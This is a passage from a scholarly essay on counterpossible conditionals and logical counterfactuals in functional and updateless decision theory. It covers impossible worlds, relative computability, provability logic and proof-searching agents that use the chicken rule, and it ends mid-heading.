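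A better reply is that context determines what we hold fixed. Someone trying to refute a supposition keeps the rest of mathematics and looks for a contradiction, while someone who wants to know what a predictor would have done sets aside whatever produces the contradiction. Williamson doubts this, arguing that if context could relax the rules of mathematics, the absurd conclusion about p! + 1 should prompt us to relax them, but the proof remains compelling. His argument isn't decisive, because a person looking for a contradiction has no reason to change the rules when she finds one. The proofs show only that people sometimes hold all of mathematics fixed under an impossible supposition.

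### Could our judgments be mistaken?

Vacuists also have to explain why the sentence about Hobbes and the children seems false. Williamson thinks that we usually assess "If A had been so, B would have been so" by imagining A, asking whether B seems right, and giving the same answer for the whole conditional. This gives us the rule of thumb that if we accept "If A, then B", we should reject "If A, then not B". If A is possible and the conditional we accept is true, the one we reject is false. If A is impossible, both conditionals are true on the vacuist view, so the rule makes us reject a true one.

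In one of Williamson's examples, we ask whether 290 would have been divisible by 3 if 289 had been. We say no, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But a longer argument supports the opposite answer. Since 289 = 3 × 96 + 1, if 3 divided 289 it would also divide 1, and so every number, including 290. Williamson describes such cases as a race in which we accept whichever answer emerges first and stop looking.

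He compares the sentence "Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs." It sounds false, but logicians now count it as true because there are no dolphins in Oxford. They took centuries to accept that such sentences are true, partly because a similar rule of thumb made this seem wrong.

The same race between derivations occurs when a functional agent reasons. In three steps, she supposes that F(x) is two-boxing, notes that the predictor ran F, and concludes that he predicted two-boxing and left the box empty. To conclude that the box is full, she would have to calculate F(x), discover that it is one-boxing, and derive "full" from the contradiction. If Williamson is right, she prefers "empty" to "full" because its derivation is shorter, which is no reason to stake $1,000,000 on it.

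However, his explanation isn't independent evidence for vacuism. It implies that we would reject some counterpossibles even if they were all true, but we would also reject them if they were false. Francesco Berto, Rohan French, Graham Priest and David Ripley criticized an early version of his paper, and he credits them with prompting him to say more about these rules of thumb. Their reply appeared in 2018 as *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. His explanation is also most plausible for snap judgments about odd examples, so non-vacuists have looked for counterpossibles that experts use with care.

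### If an undecidable problem were decidable

The philosopher Matthias Jenny found some in the theory of computation. A set of numbers is *decidable* if some algorithm can work out, for any number, whether it belongs to the set. Three famous problems, coded as sets of numbers, are not decidable:

- the validity problem: which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid?
- the halting problem: which computer programs eventually stop?
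- arithmetical truth: which sentences of arithmetic are true?

Mathematicians also study *relative* computability, which compares undecidable problems. Martin Davis introduces the subject in a 1958 textbook by asking, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, points out that this question has definite answers. If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too, but arithmetical truth would not.

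To prove such results, mathematicians imagine a computer with an *oracle*, a store of correct answers to one problem. A computer with an oracle for validity can work out which programs halt, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Jenny holds that the antecedents of these conditionals are impossible because algorithms are abstract objects that either exist necessarily or could not have existed. Even a god who knew which sentences are valid could not decide validity by following an algorithm, since none exists. Vacuism implies that if the validity problem were decidable, every problem would be. All undecidable problems would then be on a par, and the theory of relative computability would have nothing of its own to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to conclude this about an established branch of mathematics.

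A vacuist can reply that the mathematicians are speaking loosely, and perhaps mean only that a computer with complete information about validity could answer every question about halting, which is an ordinary claim about something possible. Jenny agrees that this version gives the right results. But he notes that Hartley Rogers, in the textbook that was standard for about two decades from 1967, explains the idea with counterfactuals before he mentions oracles. Rogers then uses this informal idea to reject a rival definition as too narrow, so he must have expected his readers to understand it already.

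Other paraphrases fail outright. The conditionals can't be about a machine that takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes, because such a machine could settle both problems in some pairs where neither would be decidable if the other were. Nor are the conditionals strict implications, since a true strict implication remains true when we add to its antecedent. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable but arithmetical truth would not. This conditional becomes false if we add "and arithmetical truth were decidable" to its antecedent.

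Jenny has good evidence that experts grasp something definite when they use these conditionals. He has weaker evidence that they grasp the literal meaning of a counterpossible, because the paraphrase with oracles picks out the same facts. The functional agent can't use that paraphrase, however. An oracle supplies correct answers that no algorithm could have found. An oracle for F would correctly report that F(x) is one-boxing, but she wants to suppose that F(x) is something else.

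His formal theory does not help her either. It ranks world-like points by which problems are decidable at them. At the lowest point, only the problems that are actually decidable count as decidable, and at higher points more do. A conditional is true if its consequent holds at the closest points where its antecedent holds. The ranking comes from a structure mathematicians had already worked out, but that structure concerns only how hard problems are to solve. A function that differs from F in a single output is just as computable as F, so no point in the structure represents F(x) as two-boxing.

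### How impossible worlds work

A general theory needs worlds where any impossible supposition can be true. Stalnaker's original theory included one impossible world, but every sentence was true there, so every counterpossible was true. Non-vacuists need many impossible worlds, including some where F(x) is two-boxing and the box is not full. They build their models roughly as follows.

1. Start with the possible worlds, where the usual rules apply. For example, "not B" is true at a possible world if and only if B is not true there.
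2. Add impossible worlds. We can think of each one as a list of sentences that count as true there. A list may contain "B or C" without containing B or C, or it may contain both B and "not B".
3. Evaluate □ by looking only at possible worlds. The extra worlds therefore don't affect what is necessary.
4. Rank all the worlds, possible and impossible, by their closeness to the actual one.
5. Count "If A had been so, B would have been so" as true if B is true at the closest worlds where A is true.

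David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both suspected that impossible worlds are contradictory. They argued that if "not B" is true at a world, then B is not true there, so no world can contain both. This argument relies on the usual rule for "not", which we don't apply at impossible worlds. A list can contain both B and "not B" without itself being contradictory, just as a novel can have an inconsistent plot.

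The lists have a drawback, which Williamson illustrates with "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same shrub. "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not gorse" is true at the relevant lists. Replacing the last word with "furze" gives "If this were furze but not gorse, it would be furze but not furze", which will usually be false. So replacing a word with an exact synonym can change the truth value of a conditional, just as it can when the word is inside quotation marks.

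Nolan considered adding a condition to the ranking that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world. Under this condition, impossible worlds affect a counterfactual's truth value only if its antecedent is true in no possible world, so counterfactuals with possible antecedents behave just as they do in the standard theory.

Nolan's condition has an awkward consequence for FDT. An FDT agent could take both boxes even if F(x) is one-boxing, because her hand might slip. By the condition, the closest worlds where she takes both boxes are then possible ones, so F(x) is still one-boxing there. If closeness also keeps the past fixed, the opaque box is still full, as a causal theorist would say. To get a different verdict, the agent has to suppose something about F, not just about her act.

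She might suppose that her decision algorithm, whichever one it is, outputs two-boxing. This is also possible, because she could have had a different algorithm. But Kocurek points out that FDT seems to require her to remain certain, under this supposition, that her algorithm is F. She would then be going from a possible supposition to an impossible world, which violates Nolan's condition. So a defender of FDT has to drop the condition or put F itself in the antecedent.

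### A logic that keeps axiom 4

Huang and Wen built their system, Stratified Counterpossible Logic (SCP), to separate different grades of impossibility. It has one box for metaphysical necessity and another for logical necessity, and both obey S5. Its worlds are either *normal*, where classical logic holds, or *anti-logical*, where a list determines what is true. Some normal worlds are metaphysically impossible, such as those where water is XYZ, an imaginary chemical that is not H₂O.

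For each supposition, a *selection function* picks out the worlds to consider, and a counterfactual is true if its consequent is true at all of them. In SCP, the function may select no worlds, which would again make some counterpossibles true by default. Huang and Wen therefore add an extension, SCP1, in which the function always selects at least one world. The table shows how SCP1 works.

| Supposition | Example | Worlds it may select | What we may still rely on |
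|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysically possible | I missed the bus | Metaphysically possible worlds | Classical logic and all metaphysical necessities |
| Metaphysically but not logically impossible | Water is XYZ | Normal worlds | Classical logic and all logical necessities |
| Logically impossible | Hobbes squared the circle | Anti-logical worlds | Only the supposition itself |

We can now see what happens to the proof that all counterfactuals about a different output of F are trivial. Let A again be "F(x) is two-boxing", and let F(x) be one-boxing at every normal world. Add an anti-logical world whose list includes "F(x) is two-boxing" and "The opaque box is empty", but not "The opaque box is full". Let the selection function pick only this world when we suppose A. Then, with □ standing for logical necessity:

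- □¬A is true, and so are □□¬A, □□□¬A and so on, as axiom 4 requires.
- □(A → "The box is full") is true, because A is false at every normal world.
- "If A, the box would be empty" is true.
- "If A, the box would be full" is false.

The proof of triviality goes through as far as the strict implication. It then needs the linking principle, which infers a counterfactual from a strict implication, and SCP1 has this principle only in a restricted form:

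(◊A ∧ □(A → B)) → (A > B)

We can derive the restricted form in three steps. First, if A is possible and A → B is necessary, then A → B would still be true if A were. Second, A would be true if A were. Third, since A is possible, we may apply logic inside the supposition and conclude that B would be true if A were. The first and third steps require A to be possible. David Lewis's argument for the same conclusion fails at the third step, because he too applies logic inside an impossible supposition.

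Huang and Wen prove that their systems are sound, meaning that everything provable in them is true at the normal worlds of all their models. They also prove completeness, the converse, and show that a mechanical procedure can test whether a formula is valid. One can therefore accept axiom 4, and even S5, and still consistently say that A is impossible and that some counterfactual with A as its antecedent is false.

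This does not prove the unrestricted linking principle false. SCP1 also doesn't let us reconstruct the proof about primes. If it is logically possible that there is a largest prime, then SCP1 makes it false that a contradiction would have followed, because no contradiction is true at a normal world. If it is logically impossible, we can't apply logic inside the supposition, so line 3 of the proof doesn't follow from lines 1 and 2. Huang and Wen criticize vacuism for failing to make sense of proofs by contradiction, but Williamson's theory handles these proofs better than theirs.

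The functional agent faces a similar dilemma. Huang and Wen classify squaring the circle as logically impossible, and if A is too, she can rely only on A. She may suppose that the predictor predicted two-boxing and that he fills the box only if he predicts one-boxing, but she can't infer that the box isn't full, so somebody has to include that in the list. If we instead count false arithmetic as logically possible, she can use classical logic. But the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of F together entail that F(x) is one-boxing, so at least one of them must fail at the worlds she considers, and SCP1 does not specify which.

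### Changing the interpretation

Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak proposed an account without impossible worlds in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021). They think that a counterpossible supposition changes how we interpret our words. To evaluate a counterfactual that begins "If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337", we look for a possible world and an interpretation of the words and symbols that together make "6288 + 1048 = 7337" true. We then ask whether the consequent is true at that world on the same interpretation. We reinterpret the symbols ourselves while we reason, rather than imagining people who use "+" differently, which would be an ordinary supposition about language.

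Kocurek reports that for a simple language, with the propositional connectives and a counterfactual conditional, this account yields the same logic as impossible worlds. In richer languages, the two approaches yield different logics. He also thinks the account explains how we can know counterpossibles, because it only requires us to consider alternative interpretations, which we are good at.

The difficulty lies in knowing which interpretations to consider. Suppose we let "F" stand for another function, G, which outputs two-boxing in the agent's situation. The sentence "F(x) is two-boxing" is then true. But there are at least two ways to continue:

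- We choose a world where the agent and the predictor both run G. He predicts two-boxing, and the box is empty.
- We choose a world where the predictor ran the original function, which outputs one-boxing. The box is full.

Both choices make the antecedent true. Kocurek accepts that agents use only a small set of reasonable interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable.

Jenny had already raised this difficulty for a related proposal about computability. The smallest change that makes "The validity problem is decidable" true is to apply the word "decidable" to the validity problem and nothing else. On that interpretation the halting problem is still undecidable, which is the wrong answer. To justify applying the word to the halting problem as well, we have to say that the halting problem would be decidable if the validity problem were. We would then be using the counterfactual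 to choose the interpretation that was supposed to explain it.

### Do the probabilities survive?

Even if some counterpossibles are false, a functional agent needs probabilities, such as the 99% chance that the box would have been empty. Schwarz doubts that she can have them. When she supposes that F(x) is two-boxing, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything if she wondered whether 0 = 1. But those axioms, together with the definition of F, entail that F(x) is not two-boxing. So she is certain of some statements and also certain that one of their logical consequences is false, which standard probability theory rules out.

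Kocurek states the worry in terms of contradictions. An agent who supposes "B and not B" should presumably give probability 1 to B and probability 1 to "not B", but the standard axioms require these two probabilities to add up to 1.

He replies that "not" is used in two senses. The agent reasons with her own "not", which may behave strangely under an impossible supposition. The theorist describes her using the ordinary "not", which is the one the axioms of probability are about. Suppose the agent is certain of both "B" and "not B". The theorist describes her as giving probability 1 to the points whose lists contain both sentences, and probability 0 to the points whose lists both contain and lack "B". This description does not violate the axioms.

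The reply also covers Schwarz's version. The points where the list includes the axioms of arithmetic and "F(x) is two-boxing" form an ordinary set, and the theorist can give this set probability 1. But the agent still can't assume that she should be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed they could adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from conditions on rational preference. Schwarz notes that this theorem assumes suppositions preserve coherent probabilities. Someone would have to show that coherence in the theorist's sense is enough for the theorem.

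Probabilities that satisfy the axioms also don't guarantee a meaningful expected value. Suppose the agent considers three kinds of points where F(x) is two-boxing. With probability 0.2 the list includes "The box is full" but not "The box is empty", with probability 0.3 it includes only the second sentence, and with probability 0.5 it includes both. These numbers add up to 1, as the theorist requires. But "The box is full" has a probability of 0.7 and "The box is empty" has a probability of 0.8, and nobody knows what two-boxing pays when the box is both full and empty. The theorist has to exclude points where it is both. This seems reasonable, since a different output of F is no reason to expect an impossible box, but it is a further assumption that doesn't follow from the axioms of probability.

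### Which impossible worlds are closest?

Suppose she has excluded them and her function in fact outputs one-boxing. Two kinds of impossible world remain where F(x) is two-boxing. In worlds of kind *i*, the predictor's machine still computes F, so he predicted two-boxing and left the box empty. In worlds of kind *j*, the prediction and the contents of the box are the same as in the actual world, and the machine does not compute F. The value of two-boxing depends on how she divides her probability between the two kinds.

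| Probability of *i* | Probability of *j* | Value of two-boxing | Value of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | $991,000 | $990,000 |

With the probabilities in the top row, she takes one box, as FDT recommends. With those in the bottom row, she takes both boxes and expects to gain $1,000, like a causal theorist. Nolan's condition doesn't favour either row, because worlds of both kinds are impossible, and SCP1 has models where the selection function picks *i* and models where it picks *j*.

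Brogaard and Salerno give a measure of closeness, which Williamson quotes. One impossible world is closer than another if it contains fewer sentences that conflict with the background facts we hold fixed. If there is a tie, the closer world is the one that preserves more of the implications that the speaker can recognize a priori. We can apply this measure only after deciding which facts to hold fixed, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose we hold fixed that the machine computes F, that it returned one-boxing, and that the box is full. A world of kind *i* conflicts with two of these facts and a world of kind *j* with only one, so *j* is closer and the agent should take both boxes. If we hold fixed only that the machine computes F, then *i* is closer.

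Schwarz similarly asks whether FDT would still have given its actual output in one problem if it had given a different output in another. If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of choosing a different act in the other.

Kocurek acknowledged in 2024 that no established method exists for discovering which counterpossible dependencies hold. He doubts that one ranking works for every case and suggests developing rankings for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which ranking earns them the most utility in a range of typical situations. But what they learned would depend on whether each trial included the prediction. If it did, agents who treated *i* as closest would usually earn more money. If each trial instead began with the boxes already filled, in the same way for every agent, those who treated *j* as closest would earn $1,000 more each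 time.

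## Can proof search supply logical counterfactuals?

An agent who relies on impossible worlds needs a ranking of them, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Proof search needs no ranking. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "If my output is a, the payoff is u" and takes the act with the best proved payoff. Nobody has to draw a diagram with arrows from the agent's function to its copies, either. If a predictor runs the same function in another programming language, a full description of the world implies this, and a proof can use it. Proof search was Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt to formalize UDT, after one based on diagrams.

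### An agent that looks for proofs

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described the first agent of this kind. The world is a computer program that returns a payoff. The agent is a smaller program inside it, which can read the code of both. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent's program once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. The agent has two steps:

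1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "If the output is a, the payoff is u."
2. Output the act with the highest u found.

The proofs can be in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can describe programs because we can encode a program and every step of running it as numbers.

Now offer the agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Write Five for "The agent takes the $5 bill" and Ten for "The agent takes the $10 bill". Two short proofs follow from the rules of the game, without any look at the agent's own code:

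- Five → the payoff is $5
- Ten → the payoff is $10

The agent takes the $10. Since the arrow is the material conditional and the agent doesn't take the $5 bill, the sentence about that bill is true whatever its consequent. The agent has still compared an act it takes with one it could not have taken, and it has proved nothing false.

Slepnev explains that only the conditional the agent acts on needs a true antecedent, and the agent makes it true by acting. The agent also cannot derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes one of the other acts. If it did, it could also prove that this act yields very high utility, and it would take the act, so PA would have proved something false. Slepnev hoped that such results would one day remove the need for theories of counterfactuals based on modal logic.

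A reader of the post pointed out that this argument covers the act the agent takes but not the act it rejects. Suppose the world pays $1,000 for act 1 and $5 for act 2. The agent consults a module that assigns probabilities instead of searching for proofs, and the module gives two conditionals a probability near 1: "If act 1, the payoff is $1" and "If act 2, the payoff is $5". The agent takes act 2 and gets $5, which is $995 less than act 1 would have paid, even though both conditionals are true. The conditional about act 1 is true because the agent didn't take act 1.

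PA might supply such conditionals too. A *spurious counterfactual* is a provable conditional about an act that is true only because the agent does not perform the act. According to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Benja Fallenstein was the first to see the danger. Slepnev illustrates it with an agent that checks any proof it is given and, if the proof is valid, performs the act the proof says is best. An attacker can give this agent a proof that a bad act is best, and the proof is valid only because the agent acts on it.

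### How the agent ends up with $5

No malice is needed if the agent can work out the order of its own search. The argument depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem holds for every sentence P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it also proves P. This might be surprising, since we could expect PA to prove for every P that it can be trusted about P.

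*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) applies the theorem to an agent with a halting oracle. With this imaginary device, the agent can find out whether any given program eventually stops, and so whether a search for a proof would ever succeed, so it needs no limit on the length of proofs. For each act, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves to follow from the act. Then it takes the act with the highest recorded payoff.

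Suppose the agent tests $5 first for the $5 bill, and $0 first for the $10 bill. PA can then reason as follows.

1. Five → the payoff is $5. (These are the rules of the game.)
2. The agent records $5 for the $5 bill. (Line 1 is provable, and the agent tests it first.)
3. Suppose □Five.
4. Then □¬Ten, because the agent takes only one bill.
5. Then □(Ten → the payoff is $0), because a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
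6. Then the agent records $0 for the $10 bill, because it tests $0 first.
7. Then the agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5 bill. So Five.
8. □Five → Five. (From lines 3 to 7.)
9. Five. (From line 8, by Löb's theorem.)

PA has now proved Five without any supposition. So □Five is true, and lines 4 to 7 describe what the agent actually does. It finds a proof that taking the $10 bill pays nothing, and it takes the $5. Because it doesn't take the $10 bill, the conditional it proved is vacuously true. PA also proves that taking the $10 bill pays $10, but the agent never tests that conditional, because it stops at its first success.

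The same derivation does not work for the $10 bill. If it did, PA would prove both outputs and be inconsistent. Under the assumption □Ten, the agent must still record $10 for the bill in order to take it, which requires that PA does *not* prove that the bill pays $0. But an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the bill pays $0, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on each act's real payoff and the first payoff the agent tests for that act. With two acts and no ties, the agent takes the worse act exactly when that act's real payoff and first-tested payoff are both higher than the first payoff tested for the better act. Some results for the two bills follow.

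| First payoff tested for the $5 bill | First payoff tested for the $10 bill | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $1 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

The rules of the game are the same in every row, and a counterfactual about the $10 bill should not depend on the order in which an agent checks possible answers. So these agents have not found what would have happened if they had taken the $10. The agents in the top two rows proved a conditional that was provable because of their search order.

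### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual repair is due to Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these agents with Slepnev. Before it looks at payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not perform some act, and if so, it performs that act at once. Its inventors call this "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) gives the full procedure:

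1. If the formal system proves that the output is not a, for some act a, output a.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a payoff u such that the system proves "If the output is a, the payoff is u." If there is no such payoff for some act, give up.
3. Output the act with the highest payoff found.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 bill pays $0. Since it also proves that taking the bill pays $10, it would prove ¬Ten. The first step would then make the agent take the $10 bill, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. PA therefore proves only the payoff in the rules for each bill, and the agent takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning shows that the only provable payoffs are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

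The rule works as a threat that the agent never has to carry out. If the formal system is sound and proves the utility of each act, the agent takes the best act. PA cannot prove that the agent will find only the intended conditionals, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has the same protection without a separate step. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, tries every act at each payoff, and returns the first act it proves has that payoff. In the choice between the bills, it starts with $10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $5 bill, PA would also prove that taking the $5 bill pays $10. The agent might then take the $5 bill, contrary to the proof. Benson-Tilsen considers agents that know the possible acts and payoffs but not which act pays what. He proves that for these agents, testing every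 act for the highest payoff first is the only search order that guarantees the best result.

Both versions need an oracle, which no physical machine has. Without one, the agent is a program that stops after finitely many steps, and PA can prove what it returns by tracing those steps. PA can then refute every other output, so it also proves spurious conditionals about each act the agent rejects. The agent avoids these conditionals only if its search ends before it reaches their proofs.

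The length limit in Slepnev's first version was meant to ensure this, but he disliked it because the right limit is an arbitrary number that nobody can read off from the world program. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev 2012) lets the agent set its own limit.

1. Search until there is at least one proved payoff for each act. Let L be the length of the longest proof found so far.
2. Check all proofs shorter than 10^L. If one of them proves that the output is not a, output a.
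3. Otherwise, output the act with the best payoff found in step 1.

If step 1 produced a spurious proof that the $10 bill pays $0, the intended proof that it pays $10 would still be well under the new limit. Joining the two gives a short proof of ¬Ten. In step 2 the agent would find this proof and take the $10 bill, so a sound system cannot have produced the spurious proof. The argument fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. Slepnev thought somebody could probably construct such a problem, though he hadn't found one. The guarantee also depends on how the world program is written, since an equivalent program might make the intended proof much longer. He accepted this because programs count as equivalent whenever they return the same number, and such programs need not pose the same decision problem.

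The chicken rule has drawbacks even when it works. Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and he doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also reacts only to formal proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time, so its brain scans show that it will choose 5. Scans are not proofs in PA, so they do not trigger the rule as Slepnev wrote it. An agent that had seen its own scans could be as sure that it would take the $5 as if it had proved it.

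### The logic of provability

The symbol □ has changed its meaning since the objection from S4. There it stood for necessity, and here it stands for provability in PA. Logicians study this second □ with a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. GL has the axiom K and the rule of necessitation, as S4 does, and it adds Löb's theorem in the form of an axiom:

□(□P → P) → □P

Axiom 4 follows from these, but GL does not contain axiom T, □P → P.

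| | S4 | GL |
|---|---|---|
| □P means | P is necessary | PA proves P |
| K and necessitation | Yes | Yes |
| Axiom 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Axiom T | Yes | No |
| Löb's axiom | No | Yes |
| Accessibility | Transitive, and every world is accessible from itself | Transitive, no world is accessible from itself, and every chain of steps comes to an end |

GL cannot take on T without becoming inconsistent. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

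1. □⊥ → ⊥. (T)
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥). (Necessitation, applied to line 1.)
3. ⊥. (Löb's axiom turns line 2 into □⊥, and line 1 then gives ⊥.)

The sentence in line 1 means that PA does not prove a contradiction, which is true if PA is consistent. Every other instance of T is also true if PA is sound. The problem arises when T is made an axiom, because necessitation then implies that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent.

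S4 therefore cannot describe what an agent's own formal system proves. A critic who uses S4 must take "necessary" to mean something other than provability in that system, such as truth in every possible world.

Giving up T does not prevent triviality, though. The proof that all counterfactuals about an impossible output are trivial derived □(A → B) from □¬A using only propositional logic, K and necessitation, all of which GL has. Lines 4 and 5 of the derivation about the bills take the same step, from "PA proves that the agent won't take the $10" to "PA proves that taking the $10 pays nothing". The rest of the vacuity proof used the linking principle, which a proof-searching agent follows by design because it treats every provable conditional as a counterfactual.

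The agent can avoid this problem only by making □¬A false for each of its acts, which the chicken rule does. No similar fix works against the objection from S4. If □ means necessity, □¬A is true of every output the function doesn't give, and adding a step to the program cannot change that.

### Models in which the agent takes the $5

The chicken rule leaves the agent with an output that is false but not provably false. Take the agent that follows the rule with an oracle, and let it check the $5 bill first. It takes that bill if PA proves that it won't. Otherwise it takes the $10, either because PA proves that it won't take the $10 or because $10 is the better payoff. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves:

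Five ↔ □¬Five

The agent takes exactly one bill, so this is equivalent to Ten ↔ ¬□Ten, which means that the agent takes the $10 if and only if PA does not prove that it does. Gödel built a sentence with this property to prove his first incompleteness theorem. Such a sentence is true but unprovable in PA.

So Five is false, but PA does not refute it. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any sentence that PA does not refute is true in some *model* of PA, which is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. There is therefore a model in which the agent takes the $5. Since Five is false in the ordinary natural numbers, this model must be non-standard, which means it contains 0, 1, 2 and so on but also extra elements larger than all of them.

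Those extra elements explain why the agent takes the $5 in the model. Since Five ↔ □¬Five is true there, some element must count as a proof that the agent won't take the $5, and the chicken rule then makes the agent take it. This "proof" is one of the extra elements. It satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof, but nobody could write the proof down. Such a model also satisfies "PA is inconsistent". *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) explains how a theory can imply this without being inconsistent itself. For each ordinary number, the theory proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it also implies that some number does.

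The same post reports the mathematician John Baez's worry about what "ordinary" means here. Set theory defines the natural numbers and proves that all structures that fit the definition have the same form. But set theory has unintended models of its own, and in some of them the structure that fits the definition has extra elements. The agent's choice does not depend on this, but it makes the phrase "the model in which the output is what it really is" harder to define precisely than it looks.

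These models give proof search a semantics similar to that of impossible worlds. The agent evaluates an act by checking every model of PA in which it performs the act, and accepts a payoff if it is the same in all of them. The chicken rule ensures that there is at least one such model for every act. Classical logic and all of PA's theorems hold in each model, so no model makes every statement true. The verdicts about the bills are also right, because the agent receives $5 in every model where it takes the $5 bill and $10 in every model where it takes the $10 bill.

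One commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post initially thought this might solve an old problem, because it yields a consistent theory of the consequences of every act, including those the agent does not perform. He then had second thoughts, noting that we could get consistent theories more easily by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the formal system cannot analyse. But we would first have to find every copy of the agent in the world, and in his view anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

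A variant of the game shows that a consistent theory is also weaker than a logical counterfactual. Taking the $5 bill still pays $5. Taking the $10 bill pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays $0. An agent that takes the $10 bill without searching for proofs gets $10, because PA, if sound, cannot prove that the agent won't take it. So intuitively, any agent that declined the $10 bill would have received $10 by taking it.

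Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm takes the $5. To see why, let C be the sentence Ten → □¬Ten, which means that the agent takes the $10 only if PA proves that it doesn't.

1. Suppose PA proves C. By the rules of the game, PA then proves that taking the $10 bill pays $0.
2. The agent works down from the best payoff, and by the time it reaches $5 it has a proof that the $5 bill pays $5. So it takes the $10 bill only if it finds a proof that this bill pays $10 or $5.
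3. If it does take the $10 bill, PA therefore proves two different payoffs for that act, and so proves ¬Ten.
4. Lines 1 to 3 establish □C → C, and PA can carry out the argument. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA therefore proves that taking the $10 bill pays $0, and the agent takes the $5. The agent takes the $10 only in models of PA that contain a bogus proof that it won't, and in those models the game pays $0 because that proof is present. The agent gets no warning, because it has exactly one provable payoff for each act, as the chicken rule was supposed to ensure, and PA has not refuted either act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a similar game, in which one act's payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, and the Troll Bridge problem has the same structure.

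The model differs from the ordinary numbers in the wrong way. When we ask what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10, we want to change its choice and whatever depends on that choice. The model instead changes which proofs exist, and the agent's choice changes as a result. This is like asking what would have happened if a sober man had fallen over, and considering only cases in which he was drunk.

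There are also no such models for the functions that FDT is mainly about. PA proves every true sum, so 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in all of its models, including the non-standard ones. For the same reason, if F is an ordinary program that reaches its output in finitely many steps, F(x) is the same in every model of PA. A second output appears in some model only because the agent consults an oracle whose answers PA cannot prove. Slepnev remarks that the oracle puts determinism just out of the formal system's reach.

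So these models are consistent theories in which the agent acts differently, and for some games they happen to match the counterfactuals we want. But we cannot learn from them what would have been true if a calculation had given a different result, because the calculation gives its actual result in all of them.

### Agents that do not play chicken

Soares and Fallenstein found a related failure when they used their algorithm to evaluate another agent's options. Suppose an agent can output High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its program always outputs Low. Its best act would have been High. The algorithm starts with a payoff of 3 and searches for an act that provably leads to it. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the output is Med, the payoff is 3. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it returns Med.

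The chicken rule cannot help, because the program that always outputs Low lacks the rule and does nothing else to stop PA from proving its output. Slepnev noted in 2010 that his method explains only an agent's counterfactuals about itself and fails when the agent uses it to reason about another agent.

Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a simple program is an agent, and whether we would have to ask the same question about a rock with "Low" written on it. Even if nothing counts as the best act for a rock, the failure does not depend on the program's simplicity. It occurs whenever PA proves that some act won't happen, and PA can prove this about any program that halts, however sophisticated. Proof search stops working once we learn that the antecedent is false, but a method for logical counterfactuals was supposed to keep working then, as the conditional about P = NP does.

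Proof search can give an uncomfortable result even when every proof is an intended one. Soares and Fallenstein take a game from Slepnev in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, but not the other way around. The human has heard that the agent predicts people very well, so he writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent proves that he writes 9 and that it will get $1 for writing 1 and nothing for any other number, so it writes 1.

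It seems wrong that the better predictor should lose. The human's choice rests on a belief about how the agent's algorithm works, so if the algorithm had been less accommodating, he would arguably have expected this and written a smaller number. But PA can derive the 9 from a description of the human alone, so the 9 stays fixed whatever output the agent supposes for itself. Proof search was meant to find the connections between the agent's function and the rest of the world without anyone specifying them by hand, but it finds none here because the human reasons about the agent without running its program.

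### Testing provable conditionals against Pearl's

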